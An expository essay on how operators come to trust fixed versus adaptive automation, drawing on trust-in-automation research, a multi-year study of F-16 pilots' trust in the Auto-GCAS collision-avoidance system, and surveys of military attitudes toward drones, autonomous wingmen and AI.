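# Operators' trust in fixed automation and in adaptive decision systems

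## Fixed, learned and adaptive systems, and what it means to trust one

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people rely on machines that act for them, and why they sometimes refuse to. It took shape in the 1980s around computerised decision aids and nuclear power plant control rooms, and has since spread to cockpits, cars and command posts. One of its more puzzling contrasts comes from military aviation, where a fighter pilot may leave on an automatic ground collision avoidance system that can take over the controls to pull the aircraft out of a dive, but refuse to fly alongside a machine that chooses its own tactics.

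The usual explanation for operators' apparent preference for fixed systems is that the collision-avoidance system behaves the same way on every flight, so pilots can learn it, while a system that learns, receives updates or hands tasks back and forth changes too often for that. This may be right, but pilots may also object to something else, such as how much the machine gets to decide, and the pattern may be weaker than it looks. Crews have followed fixed systems when other evidence showed them to be wrong (automation bias). People have rejected machine advice that was better than the alternative (algorithm aversion), and some operators have relied far too readily on learned systems. It is therefore an open question whether operators do trust unchanging machines more and, if so, whether change is what makes them trust other systems less.

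The word "adaptive" doesn't help here, because people use it for machines that have little in common.

### Five kinds of system

Fixed automation follows rules that engineers wrote and that do not change in service. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners, for example, tracks nearby aircraft and gives the pilots instructions to climb or descend when one comes too close. Engineers designed its logic around encounter scenarios.

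Its successor, ACAS X, does the same job but was developed differently. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, explains in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that weighted risk models, developed through machine learning, replaced the scenario-based design. A purist might call that optimisation rather than learning. Either way, the developers finish the work before the software goes on board, and the parameters stay locked afterwards, which makes ACAS X a frozen learned system. To a pilot, it is about as constant as TCAS. Engineers notice the difference because they can no longer trace each piece of a learned system's behaviour back to a written requirement.

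A versioned system changes only when a new release arrives. The large language models now in military use are versioned systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day strike campaign. Developers replace models of this kind every few months. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) directs its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

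In-service learning means that a system changes its own parameters while people are using it, as a spam filter does when its owner marks a message as junk. The FAA mentions a possible use on the ground, in maintenance software that compares a real component with a computer model of it and may be "allowed to learn over time". For aircraft in flight, the FAA still treats such learning as a research topic. Nobody can check every version of a system that keeps changing, so someone would have to vouch for the learning process itself.

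Adaptive automation changes something else entirely, namely who does which task. It need not learn anything. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review that much of the field still builds on, describe a flight-simulation experiment in which participants flew a tracking task and managed fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. In one condition the system gave the gauges back to the human for ten minutes. Those participants were afterwards substantially better at noticing when the automation failed than participants whose gauges stayed automated throughout. The rules for such a handover can be as fixed as those of TCAS. (If only the operator can move tasks across, the term is adaptable automation.)

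There seems to be no public inventory of which of these systems armed forces field. In a commentary, Kane and Chaudhry state flatly that the narrow AI systems the Pentagon has used for years do one task and "stay fixed", while generative models change with each release. Classified programmes may differ, but indirect evidence supports their claim. The Department of War is asking vendors for faster deliveries, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* similarly argues for rapid, continuous cycles of model updates. Both are plans for getting new versions to the troops, which would matter much less if the machines were improving themselves in the field. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) judged that, beyond some information-processing functions, machine-learning systems were largely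 not ready for operational deployment.

So an officer who hesitates over "adaptive AI" today is most likely looking at a frozen model that someone else may replace next quarter. Replacement is still a real change for users. If a new model arrives every three months, a crew that trains once a week gets about a dozen sessions with each version. The tactics-choosing machine in the opening contrast also need not be changing at all, because a program with fixed parameters can still respond to every move an opponent makes. It then differs from a collision-avoidance system in the breadth of its decisions, which may be what a pilot has in mind when calling it unpredictable.

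### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the outcome is certain, or the operator has nothing to lose, the operator doesn't need trust. This is a reason to be careful with laboratory studies in which the worst possible outcome is a low score.

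Lee and See group the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the automation does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process covers how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the operator. Purpose covers why designers built it and whether the crew uses it as intended.

Pilots have all three grounds for trusting TCAS: a long record, logic that an instructor can explain, and a clear purpose. A frozen learned system can build up the same kind of record, but its process is harder to explain, because the explanation would be a large table of numbers or a network of weights. A new release also weakens the record, which belongs to the old version, and in-service learning weakens it continually. The purpose stays the same through all these changes, and Lee and See point out that operators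 often start from purpose. People who had read a description of what an automatic controller was for began with a high level of trust in it, before they had seen it do much.

This suggests that trust in changing systems may be fragile rather than low. According to Lee and See, trust is fragile when it has only one basis and tends to hold up when it has several. Most of the evidence they cite concerns trust between people, so for military AI this is only a reasonable prediction. Konaev and colleagues found the same imbalance in the wider literature, where researchers have mostly studied automated and traditional expert systems and have done notably less work on autonomous systems and AI.

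The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI at all. It argues that treating software as a colleague blurs who is responsible when the software fails, and gives pilots the false impression that it will malfunction the way a human does. This argument has some merit. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers, so trust in a machine's purpose is trust in the people who built it and, if the system is updated, in the people who update it. But operators' trust in a system affects what they do, whether or not regulators use the word.

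### Too much, too little, and in the wrong place

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified how people interact with automation, using four terms that are still used today. Three of them describe operators' behaviour. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

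False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. In 1,000 flights, it will give about one true warning and ten false ones. A crew could understandably learn to ignore this alarm, even though it is excellent by the usual engineering measures.

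Abuse, the fourth term, occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for human performance and leave the operator to do the rest. The category is useful because much of what looks like an operator's bad attitude starts with designers and managers. Kane and Chaudhry make a complaint of this kind about the 30-day rule. They argue that if an organisation rushes out a model whose failures no one has mapped, operators learn not to trust it.

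Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do in the situation at hand. Consider a hypothetical target-recognition system that is right 95% of the time by day and 60% by night, or 77.5% overall if day and night cases are equally common. If the operator's trust is 77.5% in both conditions, a researcher who asks about it once, in general terms, will find a perfect match, even though the operator trusts the system too little by day and too much by night.

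The cost depends on how good the operator is alone. Say that is 80%, day or night, and there are 100 cases of each.

| What the operator does | Right by day | Right by night | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Never follows it | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Follows it by day only | 95 | 80 | 175 |

Raising or lowering the operator's trust across the board will never produce 175, because the operator has to know where the system is weak. Lee and See say trust has specificity when it follows the particular function, moment and context. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so an operator's trust has very little resolution if it is the same at 95% and 60%. Operators take time to learn where a system is weak, and what they learn applies to the version they used. A release that shifts the two percentages makes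 that knowledge out of date, even if the new system is better on average.

Calibration also assumes that somebody can tell when the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply the idea to problems where nobody can. The concept requires known correct answers, a fixed set of options and a stable reference point, and many real decisions have none of these. The objection is weak for target recognition, where the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could score Maven at 60% and human analysts at 84% in 2024. It is much stronger for a machine that chooses tactics, because even if its plan succeeds, no one will know whether another would have worked better. Often, then, there is no way to tell whether an officer who withholds trust from such a machine is well calibrated.

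### Saying and doing

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as following the system, using it or leaving it on. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't. A pilot may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or trust it fairly well but trust his own flying more. Operators can also rely on a system they don't trust much, for instance when orders require a crew to leave it on.

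Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment in which 17 military aviators handled four simulated tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. Automation was available for every task, at 70% reliability in some trials and 90% in others. Aviators who described themselves as more trusting of technology also gave higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the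 automation. The automation's reliability didn't predict use either, but the type of task did. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept the system's prompts to automate when their workload was high.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, five minutes is not long to notice that a machine is right 70% of the time rather than 90%, and participants could not crash. But the result is consistent with the larger review and with a 1994 study that Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. In that study, information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but did little to make them take its advice.

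*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, sorts the available measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. A study that uses only one of these can mislead. Questionnaires alone will probably overstate how much a better machine changes what crews do, and records of behaviour alone cannot separate trust from habit, workload or orders. The opening contrast has this weakness because leaving a collision-avoidance system on is behaviour, while reluctance about a tactical machine is often an opinion about something the pilot has never flown with. If researchers record whether pilots leave fixed automation on but use surveys to study adaptive systems, some of the difference they find will come from the change in method.

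Reliance also affects trust. Operators can watch a system that highlights possible targets without depending on it, but Lee and See observe that when automation carries out actions, operators can see how it behaves only while it is in control. Someone who keeps it off sees little of what it can do and has little reason to change their mind. A small difference in initial trust can therefore push one operator towards full automatic control and another towards full manual control of the same machine.

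## How fighter pilots came to trust an automatic collision-avoidance system

The collision-avoidance system in the opening contrast is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which has flown on operational F-16s since 2014. Researchers interviewed the test pilots who had tried it before then, and later spent three years asking squadron pilots what they thought of it. So for this fixed system, at least, the evidence covers pilots' opinions as well as whether they leave it switched on.

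The Air Force wanted the system because pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. Some pilots lose track of which way is up in cloud, some focus on a target for too long, and others faint in a hard turn as blood drains from the head. The average faint lasts 12 seconds and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At 450 knots, an aircraft covers more than six kilometres in those 27 seconds.

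### What the system does

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works in five steps. A navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The software projects the aircraft's path, builds a profile of the ground ahead from the map, and compares the path with the profile. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software waits until the last acceptable moment, then takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

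The collision-avoidance system follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn, so two jets with the same software in the same situation should do the same thing.

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid hitting the ground. Putting ground avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and many probably would if it kept pulling them out of attack runs too early. A system that occasionally acts too late is still better than one that is switched off. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record, a target based on past accidents rather than a success rate measured in service.

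### A budget of a second and a half

To find out what "too early" meant, the developers asked pilots to fly toward terrain and pull up by hand at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. These flights used time instead, which turned out to be much simpler. Pilots would accept a recovery if it was aggressive, meaning it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5-second limit held across aircraft and speeds, even though the height needed for a pull-up varies with both.

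Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. They had to fit all their uncertainty into it, including errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. At 450 knots, an aircraft flies about 350 metres in that time.

A better warning would not have been enough. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning has to come at least two seconds before the recovery must start. That is half a second too early by the pilots' own standard, and Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning at all. A Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that ground-collision rates in fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

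The developers chose the most intrusive option, having the system seize the controls, and made it acceptable by having it act later than most pilots would have. Development took more than a decade. Work began in 1984 with a radar altimeter and a limited range of flight conditions, the digital map came in the early 1990s, and the nuisance flights followed in 1997 with Swedish help.

Pilots also get a visual cue. When the software detects a possible collision, two chevrons pointing at each other appear at the sides of the head-up display. They move towards the middle and touch when the pull-up begins, so a pilot who is awake can see the recovery coming and manoeuvre first.

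### What the test pilots thought

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report interviews with 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons it displayed, and its use of the same 5-G pull-up they had learned to fly themselves.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked test pilots to plot their trust in the system against what they thought it could do, both as they remembered it from the beginning and as it was now. Eleven completed the graph. Their trust tended to start well below the line where trust matches capability and end just under it. The pilots called this healthy scepticism and considered it part of their job.

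When asked how much automation they would accept, about two-thirds of the pilots chose level seven on a ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports its actions to the human. This is some evidence against the idea that fighter pilots simply hate giving up control. However, these pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made the pilots more positive than others would be.

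In the interviews, the researchers found several reasons to expect trouble in the squadrons. Some pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. The researchers also came across the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". A rumour spread that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, although that aircraft didn't have it, and some pilots mistakenly believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used something else.

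There were also signs of too much trust. Three of the 15 said having the system would change the way they fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, since the designers assumed that pilots would fly as before. The chevrons, which make the system more predictable, could make this worse by showing a pilot how much room he has left. For this reason, developmental test pilots, who try out new equipment, typically wanted them off by default, while operational test pilots, who judge whether it is fit for service, wanted them on.

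### Three years in the squadrons

The field study ran from 2015 to 2018. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) presents the first year's survey of F-16 pilots, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) presents the first year's interviews. *Trust Research in AFRL*, a 2021 briefing by the psychologist Joseph Lyons, summarises all three years.

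| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust, in Lyons's summary | highly variable, moderate at best | moderate to high | very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and confusion was common. Early errors made them uncertain, and how much an error harmed their trust depended on what they blamed for it and what technical information they had. Units set their own policies. Some flew with Auto-GCAS off altogether, and some turned it off for formation flights, where aircraft fly close together. But pilots liked the chevrons, respected the people who had tested the system, and had heard about an early save.

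On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto-GCAS detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. The pilot survived. Lyons calls this save the tipping point of the second year, and by the third year the video of it had become "kind of legendary".

Instructors had also begun telling pilots to use a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a pilot start a recovery on purpose. Pilots could now experience the manoeuvre without coming close to a crash. By the third year, Auto-GCAS was part of the training curriculum, and squadrons had added the chevrons to practice for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at ground targets.

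Complaints about a new kind of nuisance also grew in the second year, and by the third year the engineers were preparing a fix. Trust kept rising despite the problem, which, according to Lyons, was understandable, predictable and partly under the pilots' control.

### Why one pilot's story counts for another

By the third year, roughly two-thirds of the pilots had never had Auto-GCAS take over, yet Lyons describes trust in the system as universal. Most of them must have trusted it for reasons other than their own experience of it taking over.

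Saves are much rarer than activations. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted four saved pilots by August 2016. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The highest public official count appears to be a 2022 Air Force figure of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which The Aviationist repeats. The total may well be higher now. Even so, a typical pilot could serve a whole career without being saved by the system or seeing another pilot saved.

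Pilots could learn very little about the system's most important function from their own experience alone, so they learned from each other. The test pilots had already told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did.

Constant behaviour helps pilots trust the system because it makes one pilot's experience relevant to the others. A video of one F-16 recovering is evidence about another F-16 if both run the same software. If each jet instead adjusted its trigger point to its own pilot's habits, the video would show what one jet did for one student after a particular history of flights. A pilot at another base could still find it encouraging, but he would have to ask whether his own jet had learned the same thing. A versioned system would make this easier to check, but he would still need to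 know whether his jet runs the release in the video and, if not, whether the new release changed anything that matters.

The same reasoning applies to faults. If a system always gives an unwanted pull-up in one particular manoeuvre, pilots can warn each other, expect it and work around it. This may be why the nuisance pull-ups did so little damage to pilots' trust. An unpredictable fault would be harder to learn, even if it occurred less often.

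The stories pilots share can be inaccurate. The rumour about the crashed aircraft spread the same way as the story of the student, and it also depended on pilots assuming that what happened to one jet could happen to theirs.

This is an inference from the field study. The researchers could not test it directly because no squadron flew with a version of Auto-GCAS that kept changing.

### Other explanations for the rise in trust

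The system followed fixed rules from its first day in service, but pilots' early trust in it was moderate at best. Constancy alone was therefore not enough to win their trust. It may have let good experiences add up once pilots had some, but that is a weaker claim than saying that pilots trust a machine because it doesn't change.

The survey shrank from 142 pilots to 77, and Lyons reports summaries of each year's group, not changes in individual pilots. Some of the rise in trust could therefore have come from turnover, as sceptics left and new pilots arrived who had trained with the system from the start. Enthusiasts may also have been more willing to keep answering. If the activation rates refer to the survey respondents, they correspond to about 14, 20 and 26 pilots, so the increase in direct experience is based on small numbers. The researchers also passed their findings to the engineers,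 who used them to improve the system, so the study changed the system that the pilots were rating.

I doubt that such problems explain all of the increase, because the surveys, the interviews and the changes in squadron practice all suggest that trust grew. But the problems make it hard to tell how much any one pilot's mind changed, let alone why.

The system's benefit is also unusually obvious to fighter pilots. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the rescued student visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base, they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George. George, a squadron pilot, died with a photographer in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, hit the ground. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, a re-analysis of survey data from 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought Auto-GCAS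 was and how they used it. Pilots also give up very little, since Auto-GCAS does nothing on most flights. An adaptive system with the same benefit and as few drawbacks might have won them over too.

The task is narrow as well. Auto-GCAS answers one question, whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has one basic response. Everyone agrees on what success looks like, and when an unconscious pilot comes home there is little room to argue that he would have managed without it. Benk and Sokol's objection to trust calibration, that often nobody can tell whether the machine was right, has little force here. It would have far more for an autonomous wingman, so pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS tells us little about how they would regard one. (The same narrowness makes collision avoidance attractive as a safety monitor for aircraft flown by AI.)

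Auto-GCAS also changed over time. The nuisance problem was fixed by changing the system, and in 2016 the test squadron was still testing fixes for issues that pilots had found in the field. Strictly speaking, it is a versioned system whose rules engineers write by hand. Pilots' trust was very high even though they knew a change was coming, perhaps partly because the change would remove something they disliked. This suggests that pilots don't need software to stay the same forever, but they may need changes to be rare, explained and small enough that old stories about the system still apply. The third-year results describe pilots who were still waiting for the fix, so they can't show what happened to trust after it arrived.

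### From the F-16 to the F-35

The F-35 is a partial test of how far experience with one version of the system carries over to another. Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues (2019), in *F-35 AGCAS Testing*, explain that testing on the F-35 was originally due in late 2025. Decision-makers paid for a faster schedule because they were confident in the F-16's record, and the test team could do less flight testing because the design was already mature. Tests began on 31 October 2018. Three days later, the team cleared the system for use on all developmental test flights without monitoring from a control room. It entered service in 2019.

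The F-35 version is similar to the F-16 system, but it can also control the throttle, which allows recoveries at low speed that the F-16 system couldn't attempt. The F-16 system also tended to interrupt the split-S unnecessarily. In this manoeuvre, the pilot rolls upside down and pulls through a half loop towards the ground. The F-35 software can continue the pull instead, which loses less height, so it doesn't need to intervene as early.

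Recoveries were required to begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, in line with the nuisance budget. Only 43% of the test recoveries met this limit, and only 20% did in dives steeper than 45 degrees. On average, recoveries began 1.74 seconds before the last possible moment, and the earliest began just over five seconds before it. They began too early because the aircraft recovered better than the software predicted.

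The team already knew from earlier testing that the 1.5-second rule applied only to shallow dives, which qualifies what Niedober and colleagues say about how general it is. In the shallowest group of tests, 54% of recoveries met the limit and the average was 1.51 seconds, so many of the misses in that group were probably too small for a pilot to notice. Still, a pilot who moved from the F-16 to the F-35 and relied on stories about the F-16 would understand what the system does but sometimes misjudge when it will act.

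F-16 squadrons had made the chevrons part of their strafe training, but several F-35 test pilots found them distracting during low-angle strafing. Peticolas and colleagues list the ability to turn them off for specific tasks among the issues from testing.

Institutions seem to need less similarity than this before they act on someone else's experience. According to Seapower, the US Marine Corps wanted a comparable system for its older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing the Air Force's version save several F-16 pilots. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will fit one to its Super Hornets and Growlers. These aircraft and their software differ from the F-16's. The services are relying on the idea having worked, and they can still test their own versions before pilots depend on them.

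It is not publicly known whether F-35 pilots trusted the system from the start or needed the same three years as the F-16 squadrons. Lyons mentions similar trust studies with F-35 pilots and helicopter crews but gives no results, and none seem to have been published since. The question matters because Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects the system to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and their pilots are the first large group to start with both F-16 pilots' stories about the system and a changed version of its software.

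## Why pilots and officers hesitate over machines that make wider decisions

The researchers who studied Auto-GCAS in the squadrons also asked pilots about two systems that no squadron had yet. One was an automatic air collision avoidance system, which would take the controls to stop two aircraft from colliding. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and carry out orders from the formation's lead pilot. The collision-avoidance system has only one action while the wingman has many, so the answers give some idea of how pilots' objections grow as a machine makes more of the decisions.

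The team interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots. Each read a written description of the two systems and then said what would be the biggest barrier to trusting each one. Pilots could name more than one barrier.

### One action or many

Pilots worried mainly that the collision-avoidance system would interfere with their flying. Fighter pilots sometimes fly very close to other aircraft on purpose, such as to check a colleague's jet for battle damage, and they didn't want a computer to stop them. Some feared that an automatic swerve in close formation would push one jet into another. F-16 pilots also doubted the system's reliability and the data links between aircraft, while F-22 pilots thought the system could put them at a disadvantage in combat. Pilots had much the same complaints about early nuisance pull-ups on the F-16.

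Pilots had more concerns about the wingman. The top one was workload, because a fighter pilot is already busy and would also have to direct a second aircraft. Both F-16 and F-22 pilots disliked the lack of a human decision maker on board. F-16 pilots questioned the wingman's reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that it could adapt to situations nobody had planned for. Pilots also mentioned hacking, accountability and the chance that the wingman would fly into them.

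Some pilots feared that the wingman would be too rigid, and they seemed to want it to respond "like a human". This does not fit well with the usual explanation that operators prefer fixed systems because adaptive ones might change. If pilots distrusted the wingman for that reason, we would expect them to ask for one that always does the same thing.

Pilots could, however, want a machine that handles new situations and still dislike one that changes over time. Suppose a wingman meets a type of radar jamming it has never encountered and sensibly turns away, using the same software it had last year. If it turns towards the same jamming a month later because an update has changed its tactics, the pilot has a different problem. The interviews provide evidence of the wish for flexibility but very little about how pilots feel about updates or learning. The researchers described a wingman that would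 handle its own manoeuvres and obey high-level commands, but not one that would learn from experience.

The wingman's novelty probably explains part of the longer list. Engineers had already flight-tested the collision-avoidance system, while the wingman was only a concept. After the interviews, an expert showed some pilots a video of the collision-avoidance system working in a close, high-speed pass, and their trust seemed to rise almost at once. This evidence is anecdotal because the researchers didn't measure the change. There was no comparable video of a wingman, but pilots already saw advantages in having one, such as sending it against the most dangerous targets or using it to jam missile batteries.

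### When the pilot is somewhere else

Troops can hesitate over an uncrewed aircraft even when it decides almost nothing. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) discuss a survey they ran in 2014 and early 2015 of about 450 American troops who direct, or help direct, air strikes near friendly forces. The armed drones in question then were the Predator and its relatives, including the Reaper, all flown remotely by human crews. For situations in which the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot in it.

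Macdonald and Schneider argued that troops preferred crewed aircraft partly for emotional reasons. Troops wanted pilots with "skin in the game", and a crewed aircraft overhead gave them a "warm fuzzy" feeling, as quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). Askonas and Howard replied that controllers choose aircraft by coldly assessing what each can do and how good its crew is.

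If the preference came from unfamiliarity, experience should have weakened it. Macdonald and Schneider found no statistically significant difference between respondents who had directed armed drones in combat and those who hadn't. Respondents who had worked with drones more than average were slightly more favorable toward them, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time (p = 0.308). The result for those who had more contact with drone crews was closer to significance (p = 0.1146). Both results are weak evidence that contact builds trust, but they are also compatible with no effect.

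In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018), Anderson, Blair and colleagues, a group of drone pilots and other officers, object to nearly everything about the research. They point out that controllers kept asking for drones in the war against Islamic State. In the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning that friendly troops were near enough to run a serious risk of injury. Some hit within 25 metres of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that troops refuse to trust drones when the enemy is near.

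The strike counts don't cleanly refute the survey, because they measure reliance, while the survey measured a preference between hypothetical options. Anderson and colleagues explain that the smallest guided weapons on most fighters would have killed friendly troops at that distance. Controllers may therefore have chosen the Reaper because its missile was small enough, and still have preferred a pilot overhead, other things being equal.

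The objections to the sample are harder to answer. The survey included observers who may not direct strikes, and roughly half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider also used a snowball sample, in which respondents suggest other respondents. This method tends to collect groups of friends with similar views. The 90% figure therefore can't represent American controllers in general, and it is more than a decade old. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from a Washington think tank, accepted that the survey had exposed real limitations of drones but predicted that troops would learn to trust them.

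Anderson and colleagues also note that a controller who calls in a Reaper talks to a human being over the radio, just as with a fighter. They conclude that the survey is no guide to human-machine teams, which seems right. But if the respondents did distrust the Reaper, their distrust would have come from the aircraft's limitations or from its crew being safe somewhere else, not from learning, updates or machine judgement, because the crew made the decisions. Troops may have the same objection to an autonomous wingman before they have considered what its software does.

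### What war college officers said they would trust

Interviews and preference surveys can't easily show which feature of a machine puts people off. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tried to find out with a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many features of an imaginary product at random so that a researcher can estimate how much each one matters. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine scenarios each, in which the Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The scenarios varied nine features:

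- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- precision
- autonomy
- civilian deaths
- soldiers saved
- contribution to the mission
- regulation
- which other country had adopted the technology

Officers rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives some of the larger effects.

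| Feature | Compared with | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | no regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | medium contribution | +0.05 |

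Full autonomy lowered officers' trust by about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, and civilian deaths lowered it more than three times as much. When a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, trust fell by 0.12 more than the separate effects of autonomy and lethality would predict. But officers trusted manually operated systems less than systems that shared control with a human.

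Averaged over all the other features, officers leaned slightly towards trusting even fully autonomous systems, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. These systems scored 0.59, against 0.68 for shared control, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint between distrust and trust. Systems under international rules scored 0.67 and those under American rules 0.66, a difference too small to mean anything, despite Lushenko's stress on international oversight. Officers seem to have wanted some regulation without caring much whether it was international or American.

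Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko says he had a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers that doesn't represent the US military. Each officer gave nine ratings, so he had more than 800 observations, enough to detect the larger effects. But nobody's life or career depended on the answers, and rating an imaginary machine is very different from deciding to use a real one.

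The survey also provides less evidence about the war room than the title of the 2026 article implies. Officers read about a technology that military forces use in a war, not about software that advises generals on whether to escalate one. Lushenko argues that attitudes toward the first probably carry over to the second, and suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the survey is weak evidence about staff officers' attitudes toward planning tools.

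In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in officer training took the survey. They trusted the machines more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept lower accuracy if a system contributed a lot to the mission. This could be a lasting generational difference, or it could fade once the cadets have commanded troops and had to answer for mistakes.

### A good record and a known character

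Some philosophers think that a good record can never be enough to justify trusting a machine with wide discretion. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two attitudes that people call trust. One depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, and people can have it towards any artefact, such as a rifle that has always fired. The other depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier who knows a comrade in this way can rely on him in a situation that is new to both.

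They argue that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets and responds to changes around it. Because war is complex and keeps changing, such a weapon will not be predictable enough for soldiers to trust it based on its record. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper trust that people have in each other. But armed forces, they say, buy weapons, train with them and deploy them in ways that give soldiers no chance to develop that trust.

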